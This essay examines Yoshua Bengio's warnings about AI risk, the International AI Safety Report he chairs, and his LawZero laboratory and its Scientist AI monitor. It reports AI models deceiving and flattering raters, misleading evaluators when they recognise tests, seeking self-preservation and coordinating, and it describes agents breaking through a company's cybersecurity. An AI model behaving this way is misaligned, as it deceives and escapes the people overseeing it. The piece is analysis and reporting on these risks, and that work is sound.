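In March 2023, while Hinton still worked for Google, Bengio signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, had come out about a week earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the letter, which listed propaganda, mass automation and a loss of control over AI among the dangers. More than 30,000 people signed it, including John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hinton, but the pause never happened.

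Hinton did not sign that letter, but he and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. This was a smaller commitment than a pause would have been, because the statement did not require anyone to stop anything. It also gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a reporter can cite it as evidence that the signatories take the risk seriously, but not that they agree on how large it is.

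TechCrunch published an article by Natasha Lomas on the statement the same day. Its headline credited the warning to "OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants" and named neither Bengio nor Hinton. The New York Times credited "industry leaders" and the Washington Post "tech leaders", while The Verge put "top AI researchers" ahead of chief executives. More than 100 professors of AI had signed the statement, so the headlines about executives made it look more like an industry announcement than it was. TechCrunch's headline does not show whether Lomas quoted Bengio or how she described him.

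### Why Bengio expects AI to deceive people

Bengio's later warnings are about behaviour that AI systems have already begun to show. In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) quoted him as saying that the most advanced systems were "already showing signs of self-preservation and deceptive behaviours".

Bengio's post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, traces the behaviour to two stages of training. First, a model learns to imitate text written by people who had goals, and it picks up patterns that carry those goals. Then trial and error adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Some rewards depend on the approval of human raters, which a system can win by flattering or deceiving them.

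Self-preservation follows from the subgoal argument that Hinton made in 2023. Bengio adds that survival is a common theme in human writing, so models may also learn self-preservation by imitation. He also suggests that agents with overlapping goals do better if they coordinate. He presents all of these as hypotheses, and says he uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, without implying anything about consciousness. His research qualifies him well to discuss how training shapes a network. He is more tentative about the future, writing that such behaviour "could" become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

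Four days after the post, Bengio spoke to the news agency AFP. BNN Bloomberg published the interview as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Bengio said that companies had a reason for warning that AI was "going too fast, that we're losing control". The headline presents his account of the companies' view as his own declaration, though he evidently shared the fear, adding that people like him had long expected this.

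The title in the page's code, which browsers and search engines use, was even looser: "Canadian pioneer Yoshua Bengio fears robot mutiny". Bengio said the central threat was software agents that can get past a company's cybersecurity, as a swarm of OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face in July. He described the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" and said a shutdown of the banking system would also be very serious. AFP said he had won the Turing Award with Hinton but left out LeCun, who shared the award and disagrees with their warnings.

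### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also speaks as the chair of a large scientific review. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support the review. As host, the UK government commissioned Bengio to deliver it and provided a secretariat through its AI Safety Institute (UK government, 2025). The review was modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

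Ninety-six experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Most of the others were writers or senior advisers, and Hinton was a senior adviser. The writers had full discretion over the content and recommended no specific policies. Companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed the text. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, wrote that governments and international bodies had nominated all 96 experts, but they had nominated only the 33 panel members.

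The experts studied general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, and sorted its risks into three categories:

| Category | Source of the harm | Example | Evidence in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People who want to cause harm | Fraud with a cloned voice | Many incidents, but no reliable figures on how often they happen |
| Malfunctions | AI that fails although nobody intends harm | False medical advice | Some known cases, but unclear how widespread |
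| Systemic risks | Widespread use of AI across society | One faulty model disrupting many banks at once | A possible result of a few companies dominating the market |

Loss of control belongs to the second category. The experts defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

They also described an "evidence dilemma". AI often improves faster than researchers can study its effects, so governments may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes how companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025. Tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so several developers added safeguards before releasing the models. If the models were in fact no help, the safeguards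 may have obstructed legitimate biologists needlessly, but waiting for conclusive proof of the danger might have meant waiting for an attack.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticizes the first edition for focusing mainly on technical ways to reduce risk, and the experts had called that part of their work "Technical approaches to risk management". The second edition has a section on making society more resilient, but it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Critics like Dandurand and colleagues, who worry that future dangers crowd out present ones, could reasonably see these omissions as a step backwards, although the edition still covers scams and fake sexual images.

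### The updates and the American withdrawal

Because AI changes too quickly for a yearly report, the team also issues shorter updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared on 15 October 2025. It covered reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also described a small number of studies in which models recognised they were being tested and misled evaluators about their abilities or training objectives. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cautioned that most of this evidence came from laboratories and might not apply to ordinary use. Bengio's statement at LawZero's launch four months earlier did not include this caveat. A second update, on managing risks, followed on 25 November, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International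 AI Safety Report released* (2025).

When the second edition came out on 3 February 2026, TIME reported that the United States had withheld its support. A US Commerce Department official had sat on the first advisory panel. The second had no American nominee, but all the other countries remained, 29 of them according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). The press release that AAP carried described the project as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The total exceeds 30 only if it includes the UN, the EU and the OECD, so shortening the phrase to "over 30 countries" would be wrong.

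The American decision makes the second edition less representative of the world's governments. It has little effect on the science, because researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT still took part and American AI companies still reviewed the drafts.

### What the panel adds to its chair's opinion

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a hundred experts, is a different kind of evidence from a forecast by Bengio, who chairs it. The first edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible in the next several years, while others considered it likely. The second edition said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas.

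Bengio's personal forecast is more alarming. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that AI could develop "preservation goals" of its own and might drive humanity extinct, and he expected major risks within five to ten years, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. A headline such as "100 experts warn of extinction within a decade" would attribute his forecast to people who never agreed to it. The panel's finding that AI couldn't yet escape human control rested on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

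Academic citations add to the confusion by listing the whole review under Bengio's name. The first edition has a disclaimer that the report does not represent the chair's views. The second edition has the weaker wording "does not necessarily represent". In the first edition, Bengio gave his own opinion in a separate "Chair's note" about o3, an OpenAI model whose test results arrived after the writers had finished. He called one result a breakthrough that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach".

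The panel's findings deserve more weight than the chair's forecast because people with different views, from different countries and companies, could object to them. That process also makes the panel slower and more cautious. Bengio could respond to the Hugging Face breach within weeks, but nobody had to approve what he said.

The panel is not fully independent of the two scientists either. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the review and Hinton advised on both editions, so a reporter who cites Hinton, Bengio and the review as three authorities is counting the same people twice. Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN panel argues in its first report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. That is nearly the same as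 the evidence dilemma, but the agreement means less than it would if the two bodies had different leaders.

### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers. Its announcement named donors, including the Future of Life Institute and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, but gave no total. Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* put the total at about $30 million, which Bengio expected to pay for about 18 months of basic research.

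The laboratory wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. If a doctor asked whether a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, the system would give a probability and its reasons. Its training would never reward it for what happened after it answered, so it should have no incentive to mislead. The training data would also separate facts from opinions, so that the system would learn that someone wrote a claim without automatically accepting it as true.

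Scientist AI could also supervise other systems. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a company's old files. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that this would cause serious harm and block the deletion if the chance was above a set limit.

This protection depends on how accurate the predictions are, and a plan from a more capable agent may be the hardest to predict. People could also turn the predictor back into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and having other software carry out each answer. Bengio accepts that a safe method could still do damage "in the wrong hands", which is one reason he gave LawZero a board of prominent outsiders.

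### Did Bengio become an optimist?

In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem. His work at LawZero had since made him "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few others focused on catastrophic risk share this view.

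The extinction warning that The Next Web reported later in 2026 was about three months older than Bengio's optimism. It came from the Wall Street Journal interview of October 2025, which Fortune had just republished. The Next Web's article said that Bengio had "renewed his warning", so a reader could easily conclude that the optimism hadn't lasted. The article gives the interview's date in its first paragraph, but not in its headline.

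He warned again to AFP in September and then in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, published on 24 November 2026. These warnings are consistent with what he told Goldman, because he is optimistic that a safe design exists but worried that companies are building something else. CBS introduced him as the "most professionally cited scientist alive", which is good evidence of his influence on research but little help in predicting whether companies will change course.

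### How LawZero affects his independence

LawZero's launch announcement described its nonprofit status as protection from "market and government pressures". Fifteen months later, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, several times what it had raised at launch. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. AFP reported that LawZero "was awarded $300 million", omitting the words "up to".

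Both governments nominated advisers to the safety report that Bengio chaired. The first two editions came out before the funding was announced, so the grant gives little reason to doubt them, but it would be fair to ask whether it influenced a third. The grant may also make it harder for Bengio to criticise Canadian or German AI policy.

The private donors are a different concern, because donors who fear extinction are more likely to pay for a laboratory whose founder shares their fear. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter and later gave money to LawZero, and Yuval Noah Harari, a historian on LawZero's board, signed the letter. Bengio's ties could therefore make his warnings stronger, whereas Hinton's would be more likely to soften his. But Bengio signed the letter more than two years before he founded LawZero, so the laboratory can't explain why he began to warn people.

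Bengio's optimism needs more scrutiny than his alarm, because he is judging his own laboratory's work and the interview appeared on the day LawZero announced its board. He told Goldman that people at AI companies suffer from "motivated cognition", meaning they avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said he had done the same until he began to worry about his children's future. The founder of a safety laboratory could make the same mistake if his method turned out not to work. Goldman mentioned LeCun's view that today's AI poses no catastrophic risk, but quoted no outside researcher on whether Scientist AI would succeed.
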